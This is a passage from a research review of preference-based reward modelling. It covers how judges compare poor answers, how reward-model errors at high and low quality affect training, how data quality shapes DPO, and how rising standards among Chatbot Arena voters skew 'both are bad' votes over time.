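The data include good answers as well as bad ones, but comparing shorter answers with longer ones comes closer to the question of failures. Among shorter answers, 24% failed on accuracy, and the models that clinicians preferred tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, 50% failed, and the correlation was 0.01. With only about a dozen models, and different questions for each, this difference could have several causes, but it is consistent with long, thorough-looking answers making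 it harder to tell which model is worse. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) found that correctness, completeness and plausibility (whether an explanation "sounds right", true or not) were among the best predictors of people's choices between step-by-step explanations. If both explanations reach a wrong answer, plausibility may well decide more of the choices.

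### Do judges agree less about bad work?

Agreement between judges is easier to measure than accuracy, because it doesn't require knowing the correct order. The available evidence suggests that people agree less about poor work, though it comes from quite different settings. In *Perceived Conversation Quality in Spontaneous Interactions* (2022), people who rated real conversations agreed more about the good ones. When they rated a whole group's conversation, they never agreed well about a bad one. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) asked researchers to choose between pairs of publication venues. Only 3.3% of the choices conflicted with the person's own overall ranking, and these tended to involve lower-ranked venues.

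This may be because good conversations resemble one another in the ways that matter, while bad ones can be dull, hostile or one-sided, and people differ on which is worst. Researchers probably also know less about the venues they rank low, a separate problem that wouldn't arise when someone compares two programs on a screen.

The size of the gap has a clearer effect. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed much more when choosing between a strong, a middling and a weak system than when comparing systems close in quality. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), four annotators agreed perfectly on shared pairs of tutoring replies whose scores differed by more than 0.5, but split on borderline pairs. They sided with the paper's preliminary ranking in only 88% of the wide-gap cases, so judges can agree completely with one another and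 still disagree with the measure a developer cares about.

People seem to judge more reliably when they compare than when they score. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged how images looked by scoring them and by comparing pairs, and their rankings were closer to the group's when they compared. Their scores reflected personal habits. Some people gave the highest or lowest mark to 10% of images, and others to 81%. A single model judge applies the same habits to both answers, which may be why GPT-4o did no worse when scoring than when comparing.

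None of these studies holds the quality gap within each pair constant and changes only the overall level of quality, as Yao and colleagues did with their crosswords. A direct test with people would be cheap and would need pairs of good answers and pairs of bad answers, all with the same gap on some objective measure, and several judges for each pair.

### When the order can be trusted

Judges are most reliable when they can see or count partial progress, such as when one robot is upright and the other isn't, or when one path is shorter. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors an explicit order of priorities for judging robots that couldn't yet walk. With two wrong diagnoses or two invalid proofs, there may be no agreed way to count progress, and "less wrong" can mean fewer errors, a less harmful error or an error that is easier to fix. Developers can reduce this confusion by telling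 judges which meaning to use.

A wide gap makes the choice easier still, but developers don't know the true gap in advance. They can filter pairs by the difference between a judge's scores, as a proxy for the gap, or keep only the pairs on which a judge makes the same choice whichever response comes first. Either filter discards pairs, probably mostly from the prompts where the policy's failures are most alike.

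The judge should also be able to do the task, or have enough time and tools to check the attempts. This condition is the hardest to meet, because pairs of failures are most common on tasks the policy can't do, and if the policy is already among the strongest models, few other models can do them either. A judge that can neither do the task nor check the attempts must rely mostly on how an answer looks, so its mistakes are likely to be systematic.

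Developers can check a judge before relying on it by creating pairs of failures in which they know which is worse. They could take a correct program, introduce one bug in one copy and the same bug plus two more in another, and see how often the judge prefers the first. Adding polish to the worse copy would show how easily presentation changes the result. The check covers only the kinds of error that developers think to plant, so a policy may still find a kind they didn't test.

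## Does a ranking of poor answers carry over to good ones?

Suppose judges always pick the less bad of two failures. A reward model trained on their choices learns to rank failures, but the policy benefits only if the model also scores successes above failures, and very good answers above acceptable ones. T-REX shows that a learned ranking can extend well past the behaviour in the data, but in the example of the robot that never lets go of its cup, the ranking stops just short of success. The harm from a wrong ranking depends on which answers the reward model misranks.

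### Mistakes at the top and at the bottom

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much harm a reward model's mistakes do at different levels of quality. In the usual setup they consider, a penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to its starting point. If training runs to completion, it multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score, and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

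They write the score as a function f of the true reward and make two assumptions. The true rewards of the starting policy's answers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and f only rearranges them, so the scores have the same even spread. The even spread is less restrictive than it looks, because one can define an answer's reward as the share of the starting policy's answers that it beats. The average true reward after training is then

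∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)],

where u is a score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of the answers that get it. The theorem also shows that the distance between the trained policy and the starting one is the same for every such f. A bad reward model moves the policy just as far as a perfect one, but to a worse place.

The factor e^(u/β) gives high-scoring answers much more weight. With β at 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. After training, 63% of the policy's answers come from the top tenth of scores and less than 1% from the bottom half. The table applies the formula to four reward models. "Reversed" means the model ranks that part of the answers in exactly the wrong order. The starting policy averages 0.5.

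| Penalty β | All correct | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed | Best tenth correct, rest reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.582 | 0.566 | 0.556 | 0.469 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| 0.05 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.550 | 0.842 |

With a penalty of 0.1, reversing the ranking of the worst half of answers lowers the policy's true quality by 0.002, compared with 0.305 for the best half. Zhang and colleagues conclude that mistakes among high-reward answers are the main cause of over-optimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Their conclusion holds when training moves the policy a long way. With a penalty of 1, mistakes in the two halves reduce quality by similar amounts, and a reward model that ranks only the best tenth correctly leaves the policy worse than it was before training.

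The result counts against training on failures alone, because comparisons between poor answers teach the reward model most about the region where accuracy matters least. But leaving poor answers out of the data is also risky. The reward model in the table confuses bad answers only with other bad answers, which may not matter. A reward model that never sees bad answers, like the one Tien and colleagues trained without the worst pairs, may score some of them near the top.

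The function f also gives any two answers of equal quality the same score. But real reward models make mistakes about features, such as the speed of a spinning robot arm, and these mistakes can put an answer almost anywhere in the ranking. So the theorem is useful for judging how much harm a mistake does, but of little use for predicting where mistakes are likely.

### The top of a policy that nearly always fails

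In this calculation, "top" means the top of what the current policy produces. If the policy succeeds once in a hundred attempts, nine tenths of its best tenth are failures too. The same formula, with β at 0.1, gives its success rate after one round of training, depending on where the reward model puts the successes:

| Scores of the successes | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
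| Above every failure | 1% | 9.5% |
| Just below the best failures, which make up 9% of all answers | 1% | 3.9% |
| In the middle of the failures | 1% | 0.07% |

The reward model can order the failures perfectly in all three cases. If that order doesn't carry over to successes and they get middling scores, training nearly eliminates them, which is worse than not training. But only about 2% of random pairs from this policy contain a success, so 5,000 comparisons include roughly 100 that directly show where successes rank.

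The order of the failures also matters in this round. Even in the best case, about 90% of the new policy's answers are failures, and more than half of all its answers are failures from the top tenth of the old policy's answers. The reward model's choice of failures for that top tenth therefore determines most of what judges see next. After a few successful rounds, the same failures are at the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes about their order do little harm.

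### When a near miss holds the policy back

Zhang and colleagues' theorem describes where training ends, not how long it takes. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied the path. In a simplified policy whose answers have nothing in common, training changes an answer's logit at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score. Any answer that scores below average gets pushed down, so a wrong score there usually does little harm. The same is true of answers that the policy almost never gives. A moderately high score for a common failure can do much more damage.

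Suppose a policy succeeds 1% of the time, for a reward of 1, and produces a near miss 20% of the time, for a reward of 0.8. All its other answers get −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The success's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the near miss's at 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. The near miss's logit rises more than 17 times as fast, and near misses soon make up nearly all of the policy's answers. By then the average reward is close to 0.8, and the success, now even rarer, has an advantage of only 0.2 over it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay before the policy learns to favor the success can be arbitrarily long if the success is rare enough to begin with. If the reward model gave the near miss −1 instead, the success would be the only answer whose logit rises.

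This is a problem for the view that a gap between failures is enough, because correct comparisons could teach a reward model exactly this score of 0.8. But the delay depends on how similar the answers are. When a near miss and a success share features, making one more likely also makes the other more likely, so the attraction need not slow learning. When their features point in opposite directions, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the success. A robot that carries its cup to the shelf has learned most of what it needs, while a program that returns an empty list may have to be rewritten from scratch.

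Shang and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to write answers that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could end up learning only that one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including a case where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward.

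If mistakes about below-average answers are mostly harmless, ignoring them should make it easier to predict which reward model will train a policy well. Shang and colleagues tested this with 13 reward models and four language models. They used an adjusted accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the answers that should have lost all score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Which answers a reward model misranks therefore seems to matter, but it explains only a small part of the difference between reward models.

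### Learning from good pairs and great pairs

Zhang and colleagues' remedy for mistakes at the top is to learn from better answers. They did this with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, rather than with an ordinary reward model. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric from the prompt alone, then refined it after comparing a pair of answers. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

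In one example, two great answers to a medical question identified the same dangerous blood clot and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one said the patient needed an urgent scan. GPT-4.1 added criteria, including one for the scan, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

The researchers then checked how often each rubric ranked two answers the same way GPT-4.1 did. The weaker answers came from Qwen3-8B-Base, the model they were about to train, and the stronger ones came from Qwen3-8B, a more capable related model. The last column shows how often the trained model beat Qwen3-8B on medical questions.

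| Rubric | Weaker answers ranked correctly | Stronger answers ranked correctly | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 68.9% | 49.2% | 31.4% |

Accuracy in ranking weak answers doesn't guarantee accuracy in ranking strong ones. Part of the difference comes from ties, which count as errors and are more likely when both answers meet most of the criteria. A single great pair raised accuracy by 5.5 points on strong answers but only 0.5 on weak ones, while a good pair raised both by a little under two points. The win rates followed the accuracy on strong answers, as the theorem predicts.

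Zhang and colleagues got a different result from ordinary comparisons in an additional experiment, where they trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the same medical prompts. Before training, the policy won 10.8% of its comparisons with Qwen3-8B. Its win rate rose to 26.8% with a reward model trained on pairs of its own answers, but only to 22.4% with one trained on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini pairs also led to a lower score on HealthBench, a test with criteria written by experts (0.280 against 0.304). Using both sets of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but didn't improve the HealthBench score.

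A ranking of mostly weak answers carried over well enough to more than double the win rate, while a ranking of excellent answers from another model, Gemini, was less useful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's answers. They add that other researchers have trained good reward models on other models' answers, but with far more data, up to 20 million samples. With a few thousand comparisons, it may matter more that the answers resemble the policy's own than that they are excellent.

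### The same gap at different levels

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether the level matters by keeping the quality gap constant and changing how good both answers were. They used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the student model that Geng and colleagues used. Seventeen language models supplied answers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored them from 0 to 9. The researchers built sets of 30,000 pairs with the same distribution of gaps, in which the chosen answer scored at least 8, exactly 7, or at most 6. Across six groups of benchmarks, the model trained on the highest set scored an average of 9.35 points more than the model trained on the lowest. The difference was in the same direction when a different model did the scoring.

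This is a large effect, but an answer scoring at most 6 was not necessarily a failure. In guidelines that He and colleagues wrote for another version of the scoring, 6 or 7 meant a strong answer and 4 or 5 an adequate one. The student's own answers averaged 6.69, so every chosen answer in the lowest set scored below the student's average and every one in the highest set scored above it. This fits Geng and colleagues' finding that the chosen answer should be roughly as good as those the student already produces. The 9.35 points are also the difference between the lowest and highest sets. When He and colleagues added a preference for high scores to a recipe that already controlled the gap, the average rose by 1.4 points.

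Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ran a similar test on the same student and also found that better pairs worked better. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found almost no consistent effect with two other models. Both reported win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, but they used different judges, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

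| Experiment | Before training | Lower-quality pairs | Higher-quality pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, gap of about 3.5 | 12.7 | 24.3 | 33.0 |
| Pan and colleagues, gap of about 1.4 | 12.7 | 21.3 | 28.4 |
| Pang and colleagues, no gap, Llama-3-8B | 3.73 | 2.88 | 2.68 |
| Pang and colleagues, no gap, Mistral-7B | 2.39 | 3.27 | 4.20 |

The experiments conflict less than they seem to. Pang and colleagues isolated the effect of quality level by choosing pairs of answers with equal scores. By those scores, the choice of winner was arbitrary, and Chen and colleagues had already found that ordinary DPO learns badly from ties. Without a gap in scores, the experiment can't show whether a gap teaches more at a high level than at a low one. It was also small, with 2,000 pairs in each set compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues. Results from high and low pairs differed by 0.2 points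 for one model and 0.9 for the other, and the standard errors that Pang and colleagues report for other runs range from about 0.4 to 1.8 points. Chance could easily explain why the direction of the difference changed between the models.

Pan and colleagues found that even the poorer pairs improved the student considerably in both comparisons. They also sorted several answers to each prompt into five levels of quality. Training on pairs from the two worst levels raised the win rate from 12.7 to 25.8, and training on pairs from the two best raised it to 33.6. On a smaller dataset, though, the two worst raised it only to 15.2 and lowered accuracy on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, from 74.3 to 66.5. The two best lowered that accuracy only to 72.1. Poor pairs can evidently improve one ability while damaging another.

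Part of the advantage of good pairs may come from copying the good answer rather than comparing it with the other one. Pan and colleagues used SFT to train a student on only the best answers, and its win rate reached 35.8, nearly as high as the 36.5 from DPO with the best answers against the worst. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers without changing the chosen ones added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. These results give developers a reason to collect good answers where they exist, but they don't show that a reward model learns a better ranking from pairs of them.

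### What the data cannot reach

Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO converges to if chosen and rejected answers are drawn independently:

π(y) ∝ (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β) × π₀(y),

where π_w(y) and π_l(y) are the answer's shares among the chosen and the rejected answers, and π₀ is the reference policy. They take this to mean that the quality of the chosen answers limits how good the policy can become. The formula is more generous than that. If an excellent answer makes up 3% of the chosen answers and 1% of the rejected ones, then with β at 0.1 its weight goes up by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. It can come to dominate although 97% of the chosen answers were worse. It only has to appear sometimes, and more often on the winning side.

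If successes never appear, both shares are zero and the ratio is undefined. Pan and colleagues prove a related theorem, that a DPO update doesn't change the probability of an answer the data could never include. This doesn't always hold for real language models, where answers share parameters, as the rise of "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' experiment showed. Training on failures can raise or lower the probability of a success that nobody has seen.

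### Prompts that rarely get a good answer

Sometimes the policy fails because of the prompt. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, scored 1,500 prompts from UltraFeedback for clarity, completeness and similar qualities, and had Llama-3-8B answer each one several times. The best answers to clear prompts were better than the best answers to unclear ones, and the same was true of the worst answers. So a vague prompt tends to produce pairs of failures, however capable the policy is.

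To fix this, they had the policy answer each prompt twice. If the worse answer's reward fell below a threshold, which happened for about 30% of prompts, GPT-4o criticized the prompt and rewrote it, up to three times. The policy then answered the rewritten prompt. Training Llama-3-8B with DPO on the resulting pairs raised its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 11.90 with the original prompts to 18.78. For Mistral-7B, the gain was smaller, from 12.95 to 14.60. Filtering the original data by reward, instead of rewriting prompts, lowered Llama's rate to 9.00, further evidence against throwing away the pairs that look bad.

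The gains from rewriting probably didn't come from replacing hard tasks with easy ones. Human evaluators found that 88.4% of the new prompts kept the original task, and a measure of difficulty rose slightly. But the same reward model had selected the weak prompts and labelled the pairs. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for the labels, the gain for Llama shrank from 6.9 points to 2.2. When they rewrote prompts while the policy was repeatedly generating new data and learning from it, the gains on AlpacaEval were under one point.

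The method doesn't separate the level from the gap, since a better prompt can change both. It does suggest checking whether a better prompt helps before concluding that a policy can't do a task. Rewording won't help if the policy can't prove a theorem that is already clearly stated.

### Collecting new comparisons as the policy improves

A reward model built at the start is trained mostly on low-reward answers, and the policy then moves away from them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, gives this as the reason reward models can stop matching human preferences at higher rewards, and cites Anthropic's early assistant. That project and others therefore repeated the cycle of comparing and training with answers from the updated policy.

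The formula from *Chasing the Tail* shows why repetition can help so much. We can apply it to the policy that succeeds 1% of the time, assuming that in each round the reward model learns to rank the current answers correctly and training runs to completion with β at 0.1.

| Round | Success rate when judges compare | Two failures | One success, one failure | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 98% | 2% | 0.01% |
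| 2 | 9.5% | 82% | 17% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 61% | 15% | 47% | 38% |

The success rate would pass 99% after the third round. Real projects improve more slowly, because reward models make mistakes and the starting success rate on a hard task is probably below 1%. But the kind of comparison still changes without anyone planning it. In the first round, judges mostly compare failures with each other. In the second, they often compare a failure with a success, and by the third they can often compare two successes. Each round collects labels on the answers that the previous round made common, so the ranking learned in the first round only has to hold for the next policy's answers.

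The evidence mostly favours repetition. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied it with AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback. Over successive rounds, the reward models came closer to the true preferences and the policies exploited their errors less. However, the policy often failed to recover from early over-optimization, depending on how the researchers initialized it for the next round. Tien and colleagues' robot also kept performing poorly through 50 rounds. A bad early reward model can leave the policy producing answers that are little use to compare in later rounds.

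New answers from the policy also help more when they are compared with good answers. When Pan and colleagues used fresh answers from the student as the rejected answers in 10% of their data pairs, its win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 if the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 if they were poor. He and colleagues also got better results from pairing one of the student's answers with one from another model than from using only the student's answers. However, the chosen answers have to come from a mix of both models. When every chosen answer came from another model and every rejected one from the student, the average on three benchmarks was 15.9, slightly below the student's 16.9 before any preference training.

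## Does "both are bad" mean the same thing over time and across tasks?

Projects that repeat the cycle of comparing and training collect labels over months, often from a changing group of judges. Choices between two answers can all go into one dataset, as long as people keep preferring the same kinds of answer. A "both are bad" vote also depends on the judge's acceptance threshold at the time. If judges become stricter, they may reject an answer in autumn that they accepted in spring. A reward model trained on both sets of votes then learns a zero point between the old and new thresholds.

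The largest public record of such votes comes from Chatbot Arena, which was renamed Arena in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and then picks a winner, records a tie or votes that both are bad. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading standard. They added the last two options for visitors who couldn't pick a winner, so they didn't design "both are bad" to measure quality. Under the name LMArena, the site told voters that sometimes neither answer is "up to your standards" and left the decision to them.

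### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used these votes to check whether people's standards had changed. They took 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on 2,231 pairs of models. Both models in each pair were fixed versions, meaning either dated releases that the developer promises not to change or models with published weights.

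In their account of a vote, the voter rejects both answers when the better one, as the voter sees it, falls below the voter's threshold. If the two models stay the same, a rise in rejections has three possible causes. The threshold may have risen, voters may be noticing more flaws, or the answers may have become worse for some outside reason, such as harder prompts. Chen and colleagues measured the rise by fitting

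chance of "both are bad" = a + b × (months since May 2023),

with a separate a for each pair of models. Since a absorbs how good the two models are, b reflects only changes within the same pair.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share of ties stayed level, so the extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

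The rise is more certain than its speed. Voters cast 92% of these votes in 2024, and half of the votes went to pairs with a record of about two months or less, so the trend is pieced together from many short, overlapping records. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the rise was 1.10 points a month. The month-by-month estimates rose 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, or about 1.2 points a month. The 21 points a year that Chen and colleagues quote is therefore probably too high for the whole period.

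People's choices between the answers were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that had a winner, with a trend of 0.00 points a month. The uncertainty in that trend amounts to about 1.9 points either way over the period, while rejections rose by roughly 14 points. In the 2023 data, the stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes, and settled four to six points below where it began. The evidence for a stable ranking therefore starts only in December 2023.

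The outside-option formula predicts this combination, because a higher threshold lowers both answers' chances of winning in the same proportion. For the fourteen pairs, the odds against a rejection fell from 5.5 to 3.3, which in the formula is the same as subtracting 0.5 from every reward. An answer that scored 0.3 by the standards of the earlier votes would score −0.2 by those of the later ones, and so become unacceptable.

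### Voters, prompts or the website

Chen and colleagues repeated the calculation in 28 ways and found a positive trend each time. The table includes some of these results and separate tests that follow the voters.

| Votes compared | Change in "both are bad" per month |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | +1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | +1.63 |
| Easy English prompts with a single question | +1.30 |
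| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | +1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | +1.16 |
| Only votes between two consecutive updates of the voting page | +1.03 |
| The same voter over at least a month | +1.90 |
| The same voter on the same pair of models | +2.30 |
| Each voter's first vote, by month of arrival | +1.25 |

The prompts are the weakest part of the case. The public log doesn't contain their text, only features such as language and length, and seven difficulty tags that a language model assigned. These features explain about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. Chen and colleagues estimate that unmeasured features that mattered as much as the measured ones would have to raise the explained share to 23% to account for the whole trend. That would be a large increase, but harder prompts could still account for part of the trend.

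A company can also run an unchanged model with new instructions or a lower limit on answer length. That would often change how much the model writes, so Chen and colleagues looked separately at models with stable answer length, which were only 8 of the 40 they checked. The trend was smaller among these 8, which may mean that such changes contributed to the overall trend, although these models also differ from the rest in age and quality.

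Individual voters became stricter over time, and newcomers started out stricter than earlier newcomers had. If paid judges behave the same way, a manager could not keep the threshold steady by either retaining the team or replacing it. The log identifies voters imperfectly because it tracks network addresses, which several people may share.

Chen and colleagues think that people judge an answer against the AI they have grown used to, so their standards rise as models improve. The data fit this explanation but can't confirm it, because the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, and we can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, so any effect of experience must build up slowly.

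We also can't tell from the votes whether people applied a higher threshold or read more closely. This matters for a reward model because a higher threshold lowers every score equally, while closer reading lowers the scores of answers with hidden flaws. Closer reading would probably also have helped the stronger model win more often. The stronger model didn't win more often in 2024, which is mild evidence for a higher threshold.

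Arena's visitors are volunteers with an interest in comparing AI, and the record ends in August 2024, so the drift may differ elsewhere or have slowed since. Drift can also go the other way. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research on an online labour market where average ratings rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

### Measuring the drift on other models

If a drift affects all models equally, we can measure it on some models and subtract it from the others. Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how the share of rejections changed from month to month on all pairs without that model, then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs.

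Suppose rejections on pairs that include a given model rise from 20% in March to 27% in June, while rejections on unchanged pairs that don't include it rise by 6 points. Subtracting those 6 points gives a corrected June figure of 21%, so only one point of the increase is specific to this model. In the real data, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse before the correction, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise, and one had a significant fall.

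This test shows that the models share the drift, but not that the voters caused it. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would have risen for all the models, and the correction would have removed that increase too. This is an advantage for a developer who only wants a steady threshold, because they can apply the correction without knowing the cause.

Subtracting the same number of points from every model's rejection rate seems reasonable on Arena, where rejections rose about equally fast for the weakest third of pairs (1.63 points a month) and the strongest (1.75). It can't work for a policy whose answers judges almost always accept or reject, because a share can't go below zero or above 100%. Correcting the rewards instead avoids this problem. A drop of 0.5 in every reward raises a rejection rate of 50% to 62%, but raises a rate of 5% only to 8%.

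Without a correction, the share of comparisons in which voters reject both answers is a poor measure of progress. On Arena, a model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of all comparisons in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Rho and Lee advise judging a policy by its share of rejected pairs, which assumes that the threshold for rejection doesn't move. A team that followed this advice with judges like Arena's voters could conclude that a much better policy had made no progress.

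The correction also requires old models to stay in the comparisons, and Arena doesn't guarantee that. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows it to retire a model when, for example, a newer one in the same series is available. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also says that since May 2026 the leaderboards have included votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons. Arena discards these comparisons if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from them has a winner. Anyone who extends the study to 2026 will have to separate the two kinds of vote, or rejections will seem to become rarer just because part of the data can't contain any.

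### Ties depend on the question

The threshold may also differ between tasks, and research on ties gives some indirect evidence. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned the usual assumption that a tie means two models are equally good. Rating systems borrowed from chess and video games rely on this assumption when they move the two models' ratings closer together after every tie. Tang and colleagues went through about 160,000 Arena votes in chronological order, predicting each result from the ratings so far, and tested what happened if ties left the ratings unchanged.

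Ignoring ties improved the predictions of all four rating systems tested, by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, even though the results to be predicted still included ties. With the Elo system, for example, accuracy on comparisons of search assistants rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes.

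Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on the chance of a tie. They conclude that ties reflect the question more than the models, since most models can answer easy questions and objective questions often have a single right answer.

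However, the study has only one category for ties, which apparently includes "both are bad" votes. Ties make up 30% to 40% of its votes, which is consistent with the log that Chen and colleagues used, where ordinary ties (18.7%) and "both are bad" votes (17.0%) total about 36%. Combining the two could explain why Tang and colleagues found a clear effect only for the easiest prompts. On harder prompts, voters probably find fewer pairs equally good and more pairs equally bad, and these changes would cancel out in a combined count. Chen and colleagues' figures weakly support this explanation, since "both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on easy English prompts with a single question and 17.2% on all English prompts.

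Ties are also more common when the models are similar. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were ties of either kind, compared with 35% between unrelated models. The gap mostly remained when they compared pairs with similar differences in rating. Two models can have equal ratings and write very different answers, so this doesn't contradict Tang and colleagues. The finding suggests that two attempts by the same policy, which are even more alike, would produce many ties of both kinds.

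### Counting "both are bad" as half a win

A leaderboard may collect "both are bad" votes without using the information they give about quality. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train an assistant, then asked people to compare the results using the same four buttons. They calculated ratings as Arena does, with a Bradley–Terry model in which a tie or a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each side. Their first round had 159 ties and 129 "both are bad" votes, and the ratings treat all 288 the same way, so two models that fail together on every hard prompt are not rated lower for it.

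Half a win is sensible if the only goal is a ranking, but it lets the threshold affect the ranking's scale. Take a pair with the average shares in Chen and colleagues' data: 63.9% of votes have a winner, 19.0% are ties and 17.1% are "both are bad". The stronger model wins 66.7% of the votes that have a winner. Suppose voters become stricter and ten percentage points move from votes with a winner to "both are bad", while the models and people's preference between them stay the same. The table shows each model's average score, with a win worth 100%.

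| How "both are bad" counts | Stronger model, before | Stronger, after | Weaker model, before | Weaker, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win for each | 60.7% | 59.0% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Loss for each | 52.1% | 45.5% | 30.8% | 27.4% |
| Left out | 62.9% | 62.3% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

If a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, stricter voters shrink the gap between the weaker model and the stronger one from 75 points to 63 on the scale used for chess ratings, although neither model has changed. Bakshi and colleagues found a related effect in real votes between versions of one model. When they dropped ties, the votes were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but only 1.19 times when they counted ties as half wins.

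The second row follows Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of the votes for measurement research. It records "both are bad" as zero, the same as a loss. This penalizes joint failures, but it also lowers both scores when voters become stricter. Leaving out the "both are bad" votes gives the steadiest scores of the three methods but discards the threshold. The grounded Rao–Kupper model of Frick and colleagues avoids these compromises by treating "both are bad" as a separate outcome. However, it has no term for the date, so if it is trained on votes from several years, it will average their thresholds.

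### Dated labels and fixed reference answers

None of these studies trained a reward model on labels from different periods, so applying their results to training data is an extrapolation. Arena's voters compare whole models over many prompts, while a reward model scores single answers. Paid judges with written instructions may keep a steadier threshold than volunteers. But a policy can go from useless to competent in weeks, much faster than the models on Arena improved. If judges adjust to what they see, they may accept an answer at the cold start that they would reject a month later.

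For a reward model with an outside option, the problem can be written as

P(reject both) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(A) − c) + e^(R(B) − c)),

where c is how far the threshold has risen since some starting month. If the policy's answers all improve by 0.5 and c also rises by 0.5, the share of rejections stays the same. Drift therefore brings back the problem of the missing zero, with a new unknown constant for every month. Developers can find the constant in two ways. Comparisons between old and new answers show how much the answers have improved, and new judgements of old answers show how much the threshold has risen.

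Either way, every label needs a date. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of items among those people judge, and asking each time which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Saved answers to saved prompts would be a stricter reference than Arena's unchanged models, which still get new prompts. The set has to be fairly large. With 200 independent judgements a month and a rejection rate of about 20%, the standard error of the change between two months is 4 percentage points, more than Arena's voters drifted in two months. With 800 judgements, it is 2 points. Judges may also remember answers they have seen before, so rotating them would be wise.

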